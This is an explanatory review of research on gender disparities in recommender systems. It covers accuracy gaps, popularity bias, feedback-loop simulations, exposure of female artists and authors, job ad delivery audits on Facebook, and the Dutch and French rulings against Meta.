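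SVD++ has the smallest absolute gap in precision between women and men of the four algorithms, but only because its scores are low for everyone. As a share of men's score, its gap is larger than those of ItemKNN and ListRankMF, so the precision figures don't support the paper's description of SVD++ as the fairest of the four. Women would get much better recommendations from ItemKNN (precision 0.175) than men get from SVD++ (0.133).

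The "fairest" label comes mainly from another measure, miscalibration, which here means a mismatch between the genres a user has rated and the genres the system recommends, and is unrelated to calibration in credit scoring. SVD++ was the only algorithm with a lower mismatch for women (1.130) than for men (1.156). Both figures are worse than any score from the other three algorithms, which ranged from 0.874 to 1.032, so SVD++ treats women and men similarly on this measure but matches neither group's tastes well.

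### Usage predicts accuracy better than gender does

Neophytou and colleagues examined similar factors for films and music when they reproduced the 2018 comparison by Ekstrand and colleagues. They generated 1,000 recommendations per user and scored them with NDCG and two other measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the rank of the first hit, so a first hit at rank 4 scores 1/4. Rank-biased precision (RBP) counts every hit but assumes that some users stop reading after each item. The gender gap they found with NDCG was not significant with MRR or RBP on Last.fm, or with MRR on MovieLens.

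MRR and RBP put more weight on the top of the list, so the Last.fm gap may come largely from recommendations that few people would scroll down to. But the LFM-2b experiments showed larger gaps in shorter lists. Those experiments used different data and recommended tracks instead of artists, so there may be no single pattern to explain.

Neophytou and colleagues then trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from usage (plays on Last.fm, films rated on MovieLens), the popularity of the user's choices, age, gender and, on Last.fm, country. As a check, they included the last digit of each user's ID, which should have no effect. Usage was the best predictor in both datasets, followed by popularity. In the published ranking of predictors for Last.fm, being a woman came below nine of the ten possible last digits. Gender ranked higher on MovieLens, above several of the popularity groups.

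Gender may still matter on Last.fm. When Neophytou and colleagues divided users into seven groups by usage, 16% of men were in the highest group, compared with 11% of women. A model given a person's usage therefore already has some of the information that gender would provide. The ranking also lists "male" and "female" as separate predictors, so any effect of gender may be split between them.

Popularity explains less of the gender gap in music than in films. Neophytou and colleagues gave each user a "pop-index", the largest number p such that p% of the user's items were also chosen by p% of other users. On MovieLens, people with a higher pop-index got better recommendations. On Last.fm, people with very mainstream or very distinctive tastes got better recommendations than those in between. Women's tastes on Last.fm were slightly more mainstream than men's, since about 14% of women and 20%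 of men had a pop-index of 5 or lower. Obscure taste is therefore unlikely to explain women's lower scores there.

Even if differences in usage explained the whole gap, the recommender could still be contributing to it, because poor recommendations may be the reason some women use the service less. Suppose its early suggestions suit fewer women than men, and people who get poor suggestions listen less or leave. The women who remain heavy users will be mostly those whom the service happened to suit. Comparing them with equally heavy male users could show no gap, even though the recommender had driven other women away. Neophytou and colleagues raise this possibility and add that an initial difference could grow over time. They could not test it because neither dataset shows how people's usage changed in response to recommendations.

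Low usage could also have outside causes, such as less free time or a preference for another service. Women would still get worse recommendations on average, but the best remedy might be an algorithm that learns more from short profiles, which would also help men who have them. The evidence on profile length is mixed. Ekstrand and colleagues found that it did not explain the gaps they measured, but it was strongly related to precision in the 20-group comparison. A more direct test would be to shorten men's profiles at random until they matched women's in length, retrain the algorithm and see how much of the gap remained.

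### Do recommenders push women further towards popular items?

A recommendation list can include many films that suit the user and still be more mainstream than the user would like. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* measures this with popularity lift. If the films in a group's profiles have an average popularity of 0.10 (on average, 10% of users rated each film) and the recommended films average 0.25, the lift is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.10 = 1.5. A lift of zero means that the recommended films are, on average, as popular as the films in the group's profiles.

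These are the results for women and men on MovieLens 1M. Genre mismatch runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. BMF is matrix factorisation with adjustments for each film's and each user's average rating.

| Algorithm | Lift, men | Lift, women | Genre mismatch, men | Genre mismatch, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.71 | 1.91 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| ItemKNN | 1.58 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
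| UserKNN | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| BMF | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SVD++ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Women had significantly higher lift with every algorithm except SVD++. The most-popular list helps to explain why, because everyone gets nearly the same films from it, apart from those they have already rated. Its films were 2.71 times as popular as the ones men had rated and 2.91 times as popular as the ones women had rated. Most of this 7% difference must therefore come from women having rated slightly less popular films.

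The multiple was also 7% or 8% higher for women with ItemKNN, UserKNN and BMF. That suggests these algorithms recommended about equally popular films to both groups, even though women's own choices were less popular. SVD++ seems to have adjusted to the difference, since the films it recommended were 1.33 times as popular as the user's own for both women and men.

Lift differs much less between women and men than between people with niche and mainstream tastes. The same study divided users into ten groups by the popularity of the films they had rated. With ItemKNN, the group with the most obscure tastes had a lift of 12.19, and the most mainstream group had 0.46. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since lift is a ratio and a niche user starts from a very low figure, but a man who likes obscure films is still affected far more than a typical woman.

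Lesota and colleagues ran a similar test on music. They gave each user as many recommendations as there were tracks in that user's history and compared the average popularity of the two sets. The table shows the change for the median user, along with the gap in NDCG for the top ten:

| Algorithm | Change in popularity, men | Change in popularity, women | Accuracy gap as a share of men's score |
|---|---|---|---|
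| MultiVAE | +302% | +314% | 13% |
| ALS | +119% | +132% | 12% |
| SLIM | +52% | +43% | 16% |
| ItemKNN | +9% | +12% | 17% |
| BPR | −50% | −44% | 11% |

Lesota and colleagues found that four of the five algorithms gave women more popularity-biased results than men, while SLIM did the reverse. BPR is one of the four even though it recommended tracks that were less popular on average than the ones people already played, because the drop in popularity was smaller for women. The choice of algorithm makes far more difference than gender does. A woman would see much less popularity bias with ItemKNN than a man would with ALS.

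The table also gives a reason to doubt that popularity bias causes the accuracy gap in music. ItemKNN has the largest accuracy gap relative to men's score, but its recommendations are only slightly more popular than users' own tracks. SLIM has the second largest gap, and it shifts women towards popular tracks less than it shifts men. MultiVAE has by far the strongest popularity bias and a smaller accuracy gap than either. Popularity bias may still harm women who want less mainstream music, but reducing it might not raise their NDCG scores much.

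Averages can also hide a mismatch between recommendations and a user's tastes. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) point out that popularity lift is sensitive to a few very popular items. If someone has watched nine films with 100 ratings each and one with 3,000, the average is 390. Ten recommendations with 390 ratings each would then have a lift of zero, although each is nearly four times as popular as most of what this person watches. Lesota and colleagues therefore calculated medians as well. With BPR, the median popularity of recommendations was 4% higher than that of users' own tracks for women and 6% lower for men, while the average was much lower for both groups.

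Newer recommenders may not have the same bias. Schirmer and colleagues tested SASRec, a transformer model that predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. On MovieLens 1M, it tended to recommend slightly less popular films than those in users' histories. They did not report results by gender, so SASRec could still suit men's tastes better than women's.

Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that the items with the most ratings also tend to have the highest ratings, and that both factors lead an algorithm to recommend them. To separate the two effects, they changed five-star ratings of popular items to one star and retrained a matrix-factorisation model. The items had as many ratings as before, but the model recommended a wider range of other items. The number of ratings is therefore only part of the reason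 popular items crowd out the rest.

Accuracy fell in that experiment, possibly because the hidden test ratings also favoured popular items. The gender comparisons have the same problem, since recommending a good but obscure film counts as a success only if the user had already rated it. Mansoury and colleagues measured how often items appeared in recommendations, not how well the recommendations suited different users. Women on MovieLens, whose choices are slightly less popular, might lose more than men from the combination of few ratings and low ones, but none of these studies tested this.

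## How recommendations feed back into the data

The comparisons so far test a recommender once, on existing records. A recommender in use also helps create new records, because people choose from what it shows them, the service stores those choices, and the next version of the model learns from them. This feedback loop could widen or narrow a gap between women and men.

### One turn of the loop

Mansoury and colleagues simulated the loop in 2020 on MovieLens 1M, where men gave three-quarters of the ratings. They had no live service to experiment on, so they replaced viewers' reactions with rules. Each round goes like this:

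1. Train the recommender on 80% of the ratings and keep 20% for testing.
2. Produce a list of recommendations for every user.
3. Decide at random which films each user accepts. The probability for the film at rank r is e^(αr), where α is a negative number.
4. Give each accepted film a rating and add it to the user's profile, unless it is already there.
5. Start again with the enlarged data.

With α = −0.3, for example, a user has a 74% chance of accepting the first film, a 22% chance of accepting the fifth and a 5% chance of accepting the tenth. The probability doesn't depend on what the film is, so someone who hates horror is as likely as a horror fan to accept a horror film at rank 1.

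Step 4 calculates a rating by adding the user's average rating, the film's average multiplied by the spread of the user's ratings, and random noise, then rounding the result and limiting it to between 1 and 5 stars. Taken literally, this formula gives almost every film 5 stars. For example, a user who averages 3.6 with a spread of 1 would give a film that averages 3.5 a rating of 7.1 before the limit is applied. The researchers may have rescaled the films' averages first. If they didn't, the problem would mainly affect UserKNN, because the other two algorithms, BPR and the most-popular list, don't use the number of stars.

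### Why popular films gain

Mansoury and colleagues also give a short argument for why average popularity should rise with each turn. Suppose the data contain |D| ratings of films whose average popularity is P, and the recommended films are more popular than that by θ. Users accept K recommendations. The new average is

(|D|·P + K·(P + θ)) / (|D| + K) = P + K·θ / (|D| + K)

In a hypothetical dataset of a million ratings, the rated films have an average popularity of 1,000 ratings. The recommended films average 1,500, and users accept 50,000 recommendations, each of which adds a rating to the data. The average popularity in the data rises by 50,000 × 500 / 1,050,000, or about 24, to 1,024. If the next recommendations are again 500 above the average, they will average 1,524.

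The argument assumes that θ is positive, meaning the recommender already has a popularity bias. If θ is negative, the same formula makes the average fall. A negative θ is possible. On the LFM-2b music data, for example, BPR recommended tracks only about half as popular as the ones people already played. The argument also assumes that θ doesn't fall too far from one round to the next. If it dropped below 476 in this example, the second round's recommendations would be less popular than the first's.

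In the simulation, average popularity rose over 20 rounds with all three algorithms. It rose fastest with BPR, so the same algorithm can behave very differently on different data. The share of films that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell, again most clearly with BPR.

### Women's records drift further than men's

To see how the loop changed users' profiles, Mansoury and colleagues described each profile by its mix of 18 genres. They measured how much two mixes differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical and larger the more they differ.

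Women's and men's profiles became much more alike under every algorithm. Women's profiles moved towards the whole population's initial mix, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also ended significantly further from where they started than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's larger share of the ratings, which makes films that men have rated more likely to be recommended. As in the earlier example of song ratings, the overall average is closer to men's tastes. Suppose men give three quarters of the ratings, and action films make up 60% of men's ratings and 40% of women's. The overall figure is then 55%, so a recommender that shows everyone this mix can move women's profiles by up to 15 points but men's by only 5. In this case, the number of men in the data does directly affect outcomes for women.

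It can't be the whole explanation, because if the loop simply pulled everyone towards the initial average, men's profiles would have moved closer to it too. The most popular films may have a genre mix that differs from the average of all ratings.

Profile length probably contributes as well. Women in MovieLens 1M have 144 ratings on average and men have 174. If the loop adds 50 films to each profile, the new films make up 26% of the average woman's profile and 22% of the average man's. Women's profiles would change more even in a dataset with as many women as men. The simulation doesn't separate these causes.

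### A changed record or a changed taste?

Mansoury and colleagues specify that the system's representation of users' preferences changed, not the preferences themselves. The simulated women had no preferences that could change, since they accepted films based on rank. The simulation then added those films to their profiles.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a loop in which recommendations change the person, as when news articles shift a reader's political opinions, from one in which they change only what the system observes, such as how long someone looked at an item. A woman who watches a thriller because it was at the top of the screen leaves the same record as a woman who has come to love thrillers. The next model will recommend more thrillers to both, leaving only the first woman worse off.

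Users who get poor recommendations may also leave, and the service then collects even less data about people like them. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which a new user replaced each one who left the platform. One of the two groups ended up as 8.9% of users, although it was not underrepresented at the start.

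A male majority could therefore be a result of poor recommendations for women as well as a cause of them. Mansoury and colleagues could not observe this, because their simulation kept the same users throughout. Pagan and colleagues also stress that a loop can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it. (Lending has its own version of the loop, since a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved.)

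### When the women are the artists

The loop also affects the people whose work a service recommends. Here, most of the artists are men, whatever the gender of the listeners.

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer began *Break the Loop* (2021) by interviewing nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that promoting women's music was important. One suggested doing it gradually so that users wouldn't leave.

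The researchers then tested the matrix-factorisation method ALS on the Last.fm records of about 112,000 listeners. Women were 23% of the solo artists whose gender they could find. These are the results for artist recommendations, with positions counted from 0:

| Recommender | Women among recommended artists | Average position of first woman | Average position of first man | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
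| ALS | 25.4% | 6.8 | 0.6 | 0.341 |
| Most popular artists | 32.4% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.112 |
| Random | 23.3% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

ALS recommended women almost exactly as often as people already listened to them (25.3%). But the first woman appeared, on average, in nearly eighth place in a listener's list of recommendations, and in ninth place in an older Last.fm dataset.

Much of the delay before the first woman appears in ALS's lists could come from listeners who play very few women and get recommendations to match, rather than from ALS ranking women below men. If every list were 25% women in random order, the first woman would be at position 2.9 on average. If half the listeners instead got lists with 43% women and the other half got lists with 8%, the overall share would still be about 25%, but the first woman would be at position 1.3 on average for one half and 11.5 for the other, which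 averages 6.4. Even then, a new female artist would find it hard to reach the listeners who play very few women.

Ferraro and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by moving every man down λ places. With λ = 7, a woman overtakes any man fewer than seven places above her. They simulated the feedback loop for 20 rounds, with every simulated listener playing all ten recommended artists in each round.

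With λ = 7, women's share of the recommendations ended almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening, and NDCG was 4.9% lower on average than without the correction. With λ = 20, the share rose by more than 6 points and NDCG fell by 15.0%. Less correction was needed over the rounds because ALS learned from the new plays and began to recommend more women by itself.

The simulation shows that ALS carries a change in listening forward after retraining. Listening was bound to change because the simulated listeners played whatever was recommended. The simulation does not test whether real listeners would play the extra women artists.

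### Do book recommenders pass on readers' leanings?

Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, looked closely at a single turn of the loop. They took 1,000 readers from each of three sites, produced 50 recommendations per reader, and compared the authors' gender with that in the reader's own profile. Women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress records whose author's gender is known. Their share was higher on all three sites:

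| Share written by women | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books with at least one reader | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Average reader's profile | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Recommendations, UserKNN | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Recommendations, ItemKNN | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Recommendations, ALS | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Recommendations, BPR | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

These algorithms used only whether someone had read or rated a book. On average, their recommendations were within about 4 points of readers' profiles, sometimes above and sometimes below. The recommendations did not generally shift towards male authors, even though men wrote most of the books.

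An average can hide what happens to individual readers, so Ekstrand and Kluver also fitted a line for each algorithm:

log-odds of a woman author in the recommendations = b + s × log-odds in the profile

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even split. If b is 0 and s is 1, the share of books by women in a reader's recommendations matches the share in the reader's own books. If s is 0.5 instead, a reader whose books are 80% by women gets recommendations that are 67% by women.

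Most of the algorithms in the table had slopes above 0.5. When the researchers used star ratings instead, the slopes were small and b was negative, so a reader with an even split was recommended more men than women. With s = 0.2 and b = −0.4, for instance, the reader with 80% women would get 47% women, and the reader with 50% would get 40%.

Small slopes matter more when the loop repeats. If these last two readers chose only books the algorithm recommended, and the line stayed the same, about 38% of their books would eventually be by women, whatever share they started with. This is an extreme case, because real readers also find books in other ways and retraining would change the line. Ekstrand and Kluver did not simulate further rounds.

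On Goodreads, the ALS algorithm lost 4.8% of its accuracy when each recommendation list had to contain about as many women as men. It lost 3.1% when each list instead had to match the reader's own balance of women and men.

### How much depends on the invented user?

Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tested whether assumptions about listeners change the results for female artists. They used four kinds of simulated listener:

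- One plays all ten recommended artists.
- One plays each of them with a probability of 50%.
- One goes down the list, plays each artist with a probability of 50%, and has a 30% chance of stopping after each one. This listener plays about 1.6 artists per round.
- One behaves like the third but is 10% more likely to play men.

Over five rounds with the ALS and BPR algorithms, female artists' exposure depended little on the kind of listener and much more on the re-ranking method. Moving male artists down seven places improved women's overall exposure the most. Exposure was also less equal among female artists than among male artists, with a small fraction of the women getting most of it.

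The results hold for simulated listeners who play ten artists and for those who play fewer than two. But the fourth listener is only mildly biased, and none of the four chooses artists by taste. A listener who skipped most women artists they didn't know would be a harder test, and the researchers say they plan to try more heavily biased models.

A second problem is that records can change without any recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, with monthly retraining. Individual users' choices became less varied over time whether they followed recommendations always, sometimes or never. The simulation's model of unaided choice draws heavily on popular items and the user's own past, which could produce this narrowing by itself. Mansoury and colleagues had no comparison without recommendations,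 so some of the drift they found might also occur without a recommender.

Whether users grow more alike seems to depend on the setting. Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight algorithms on data from Amazon and Last.fm. On Amazon, three of them more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases when users always followed recommendations, compared with when they never did. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm, ItemKNN, slightly reduced the overlap. The concentration of demand on popular items also grew more slowly over time. Both datasets record gender, but the study doesn't compare women and men.

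Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran a longer loop of 50 rounds on four datasets, including MovieLens 1M. Each user picked one item at random from the top 30. Adding ratings makes the average film more popular even if the recommendations are random, here by about two ratings per round. The recommended films gained considerably more. This supports the 2020 finding on popularity with a different rule for users' choices, but Holzleitner and colleagues leave gender to future work.

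Two related simulations suggest that minorities can lose out over many rounds of recommendations. In *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024), most algorithms reduced the share of local musicians in their recommendations, and the long-term effect was greatest for listeners from less represented countries, such as Finland. Holzleitner and colleagues also describe a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of services that, like LinkedIn, suggest people to connect with. The feedback loop favoured the male majority, and the minority remained at a disadvantage even after corrections.

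### Evidence from real users

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) uses Spotify's own data. Over 30 days, women and mixed-gender groups received 21.75% of the streams that users chose for themselves and 23.55% of those from recommendations, which included playlists by human editors. Recommendations were therefore slightly more favourable to these artists than listeners' own choices were.

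Epps-Darling and colleagues found that, among 200,000 paying users in the US, those who heard more female artists in recommended playlists also chose more female artists themselves. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer describe this as evidence that recommending more women led people to listen to more women, but Epps-Darling and colleagues say their results are not causal. Someone who already likes female artists will both choose them and get them as recommendations, so the same pattern would appear even if recommendations had no influence.

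A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended, and the platform kept recommending more celebrity videos to these users.

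Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, it had little data to correct the estimate until the campaign supplied some. A recommender trained mostly on men's choices could similarly underestimate women's interest in some items, and keep doing so because it never shows women those items. The experiment is good evidence that this feedback loop operates on real users, but it was not designed to test whether the loop affects women and men differently.

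## When women and men are shown different jobs, news and videos

A recommender can be equally accurate for women and men and still show them different things. Scores such as NDCG measure how many of the recommended items people chose, regardless of what those items were. If women click on the badly paid jobs they see as often as men click on the well-paid jobs they see, the accuracy gap is zero.

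Suppose a service can show each visitor one of two jobs, an engineering job that pays £60,000 or an office job that pays £30,000. Among men, 30% would click on the engineering job and 20% on the office job. For women, the figures are reversed. Men made up three-quarters of past visitors, and the service shows whichever job has the higher predicted click rate.

| Model | Men see | Women see | Men who click | Women who click |
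|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-blind | Engineering | Engineering | 30% | 20% |
| Gender-aware | Engineering | Office | 30% | 30% |

The gender-aware model closes the accuracy gap, but it shows no women the engineering job, including the 20% who would have clicked on it. The gender-blind model predicts an average click rate of 27.5% for the engineering job and 22.5% for the office job, so it shows everyone the engineering job. The male majority makes this model less accurate for women, but also leads it to show them the better-paid job. The number of men doesn't affect the gender-aware model, because it compares the two jobs separately within each gender.

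A system that knew more about each person could pick out the women who want engineering jobs. Whether it does depends on why women and men see different things, and there are three main causes:

- **The user's own clicks.** A woman sees nursing jobs because she has clicked on nursing jobs.
- **Patterns learned from others of the same gender.** A woman who has never clicked on a job sees nursing jobs because other women clicked on them.
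- **Prices and targeting.** An advertiser asks for a male audience, or women cost more to reach, so an ad goes mostly to men.

### Similar precision, different genres

Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, argue that comparing accuracy scores is not enough. In their example, a man has watched many action and science-fiction films and some romances, and a woman many dramas and a few action films. A system that has learned stereotyped patterns might gradually stop recommending romances to him and action films to her, even though they enjoy those films.

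Precision can miss this. In an invented example, a man's hidden test films are eight action films and two romances, and a woman's are eight dramas and two action films. The system recommends ten action films to him and ten dramas to her, and each list includes four of that person's hidden films. Precision is 40% for both, even though his list has no romances and hers has no action films.

Kheya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the top ten recommendations from four algorithms. Precision was similar for women and men, but women got more romances and men got more action films. (This is not a general rule, since the 2020 tests on MovieLens 1M found much lower precision for women.)

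The difference score is the sum of the gaps between each genre's average share of women's recommendations and its average share of men's. A film with two genres counts as half a film in each. If men's lists are 30% action and 10% romance, women's are 20% of each, and the other genres match, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half the score, here 10%, is the share of women's recommendations that would have to change genre to match men's.

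These are the scores for fifty recommendations per user on MovieLens 1M. VAE-CF is the same type of neural network as MultiVAE, and NeuMF is a form of neural collaborative filtering.

| Algorithm | Genre difference between women and men | NDCG, all users |
|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| ItemKNN | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| VAE-CF | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| NeuMF | 0.310 | 0.134 |

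With NeuMF, about 15% of women's recommendations would have to change genre to match men's. UserKNN had almost no genre difference, but it also found very few of the films that people had chosen. A recommender that gave everyone the same ten films would have a perfect score of zero, so a low score can mean that the system hardly personalises.

The three most accurate algorithms had smaller genre differences on an older MovieLens dataset with only 943 users: 0.029 for matrix factorisation, 0.019 for VAE-CF and 0.172 for NeuMF. Kheya and colleagues suggest that VAE-CF had too few records in that dataset to learn gendered preferences. If so, collecting more records from women could make their recommendations more accurate and more different from men's.

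A film recommender can score well above zero without discriminating, because the score ignores what people had already watched. If women in the data watched more romances, a recommender that matched everyone's tastes perfectly would still have a positive score. Kheya and colleagues therefore go too far in describing any score well above zero as discriminatory. Comparing recommendations with each user's own history is more informative. If 20% of a woman's films are romances and 35% of her recommendations are, her viewing history doesn't explain the extra 15 percentage points. Kheya and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tsintzou and colleagues in which UserKNN amplified men's existing preference for action films.

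Matching job recommendations to someone's history may also be the wrong goal, since a woman can't have clicked on jobs she never saw. Kheya and colleagues would give more weight to showing women and men equal lists when recommending jobs and housing, and more weight to personal taste when recommending films.

### Job ads and the price of an audience

The best-known tests of real systems concern job ads. In 2015, Datta, Tschantz and Datta used automated browsers that behaved identically but had different genders in their Google ad settings. Those set to female received fewer ads for highly paid jobs. The browsers' own clicks can't explain the difference, but the advertiser might have targeted men, women might have cost more to reach, or Google's software might have shown women fewer such ads because women had rarely clicked on them. Researchers outside the company can't easily tell which explanation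 is right.

In a 2019 paper, Lambrecht and Tucker studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women and men equally, but more men saw it. They attributed the gap to the price of advertising, which has nothing to do with majority-male data. Young women are more expensive to reach than young men because many advertisers compete to reach them.

Suppose showing the ad to 1,000 men costs £5 and showing it to 1,000 women costs £8, and that 1.0% of the men and 1.2% of the women click on it.

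| £100 spent on | Views | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,000 | 200 |
| Women | 12,500 | 150 |

An algorithm designed to get the most clicks for the money will show the ad to men, even though women are more interested. Training it on more women's records wouldn't help, because its click rates are already right. Women would have to click 1.6 times as often as men before showing them the ad brought more clicks for the money.

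### Audits that hold the price constant

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), for which researchers bought their own ads on Facebook, reports that competition between advertisers was enough to skew an ad's audience, but that the ad's content also mattered. When Facebook was optimising for clicks, ads with the same targeting options reached very different mixes of women and men depending only on their text and images. A higher price for reaching women can't easily explain this, since it would apply to all the ads.

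Changing only the image also had a significant effect. The researchers concluded that Facebook probably classifies images automatically, and that this can skew an ad's audience from the start of its run. This early skew probably comes from Facebook's estimate of who will find the ad relevant, since viewers' reactions to the ad can't fully explain a skew that begins before anyone has reacted. Facebook presumably bases its estimate on how people responded to earlier ads, though an outside test can't confirm this.

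In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared pairs of ads for similar jobs, because Facebook could otherwise argue that some jobs need qualifications that more men than women have. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's and at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. The two jobs have similar requirements, but Domino's drivers are more often men. The researchers ran both ads on Facebook and LinkedIn.

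On Facebook, the audience for the Domino's ad had a higher proportion of men than the audience for the Instacart ad, and the difference was statistically significant. LinkedIn's delivery of the two ads showed no gender skew.

The paired design rules out several explanations. The researchers placed both ads, so the employers' targeting played no part. Competition for women's attention and the number of women who use the site should affect both ads about equally. The remaining explanation is that Facebook predicted a different audience for each employer, in line with who already works there. LinkedIn's result suggests that such a skew is avoidable, at least for driving jobs.

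The design still can't show whether women saw the Instacart ad because they had used Instacart or clicked on its ads before, or because Facebook inferred their interest from what other women did. The comparison also doesn't show whether women lost out, which depends on the pay and conditions at each company.

### The Dutch and French decisions on Facebook

The campaign group Global Witness ran a simpler test with starker results. The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral images and wording, and paid to run them on Facebook for about a week, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the tests covered the Netherlands and five other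 countries.

Men made up 90.9% of the people who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Women made up 78.6% of those who saw ads for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

Price can't be the main cause of the skew, because a higher price for reaching women would have shifted both kinds of ad towards men. Price might help explain why the skew was weaker for preschool teacher ads, but so might a larger number of men on Facebook or a weaker stereotype. The test can't show how much of the skew came from users' own clicks.

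Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta Ireland, the company responsible for Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts people of one gender at a disadvantage.

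The complainants' lawyers set out the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*:

1. Showing job ads on Facebook is a service, so Dutch equal-treatment law applies to it.
2. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination.
3. Meta Ireland then had to refute the presumption, and it failed to.
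4. Meta Ireland has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. It had not shown that it was doing so.

Under this reasoning, the complainants didn't have to prove whether the skew came from users' own clicks, other people's clicks or the use of gender as an input. This matters because only Meta has the data to find out.

Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that it uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad. If gender is an input, the algorithm can apply what it has learned from other women to a particular woman without inferring her gender from her clicks. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had also reported differences between age groups. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

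Meta also points to limits on what advertisers can do. After a US case about housing ads, a spokesperson said of job, housing and credit ads: "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender" (quoted in MediaLaws's account of the Dutch decision). This rule stops an employer from requesting a male audience, but the algorithm can still show the ad mainly to men, which is what the complaints were about. In the US housing case, Facebook had also agreed to develop a new system to address discrimination in ad delivery.

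France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination based on sex and recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make their job ads non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta had three months to report what it had done. In early November, a Meta spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

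The French deadline passed in January 2026. Bannor's October 2026 interview describes the Dutch decision as a precedent but mentions no change to the algorithm since then.

### Political news on YouTube

Job ads involve advertisers and prices, but no employer bids for viewers of ordinary video recommendations. Those rely on users' own clicks and on patterns learned from other users. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, tested whether accounts with typically male and typically female viewing habits get different political videos on YouTube.

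The researchers set up 160 automated accounts, 80 "male-coded" and 80 "female-coded". The only signal of gender was what the accounts watched. Male-coded accounts watched videos about cars, sports and gaming, while female-coded accounts watched "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs". The researchers based these categories on earlier work on who watches what.

Each account began with ten chosen videos, eight from its gendered categories and two from "News & Politics". It then made 150 choices from YouTube's recommendations, again with 80% of clicks on its gendered categories and 20% on news and politics. Both groups therefore followed the same rule on how much political content to click. These are the average results for the last 50 choices:

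| | Female-coded | Male-coded |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all recommendations** | | |
| News and politics | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| The account's gendered categories | 48.1% | 53.0% |
| **Share of political recommendations** | | |
| Law and crime | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| Defence | 17.3% | 24.5% |
| Macroeconomics | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Neutral | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| Left-leaning | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| Right-leaning | 12.5% | 11.5% |

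YouTube offered about 21 videos at each step, and female-coded accounts got more political news among them than male-coded accounts did (3.6 videos against 2.8, on average). The share of political news varied a lot between accounts. If the shares followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen female-coded account would get more political news than a randomly chosen male-coded one about 62% of the time.

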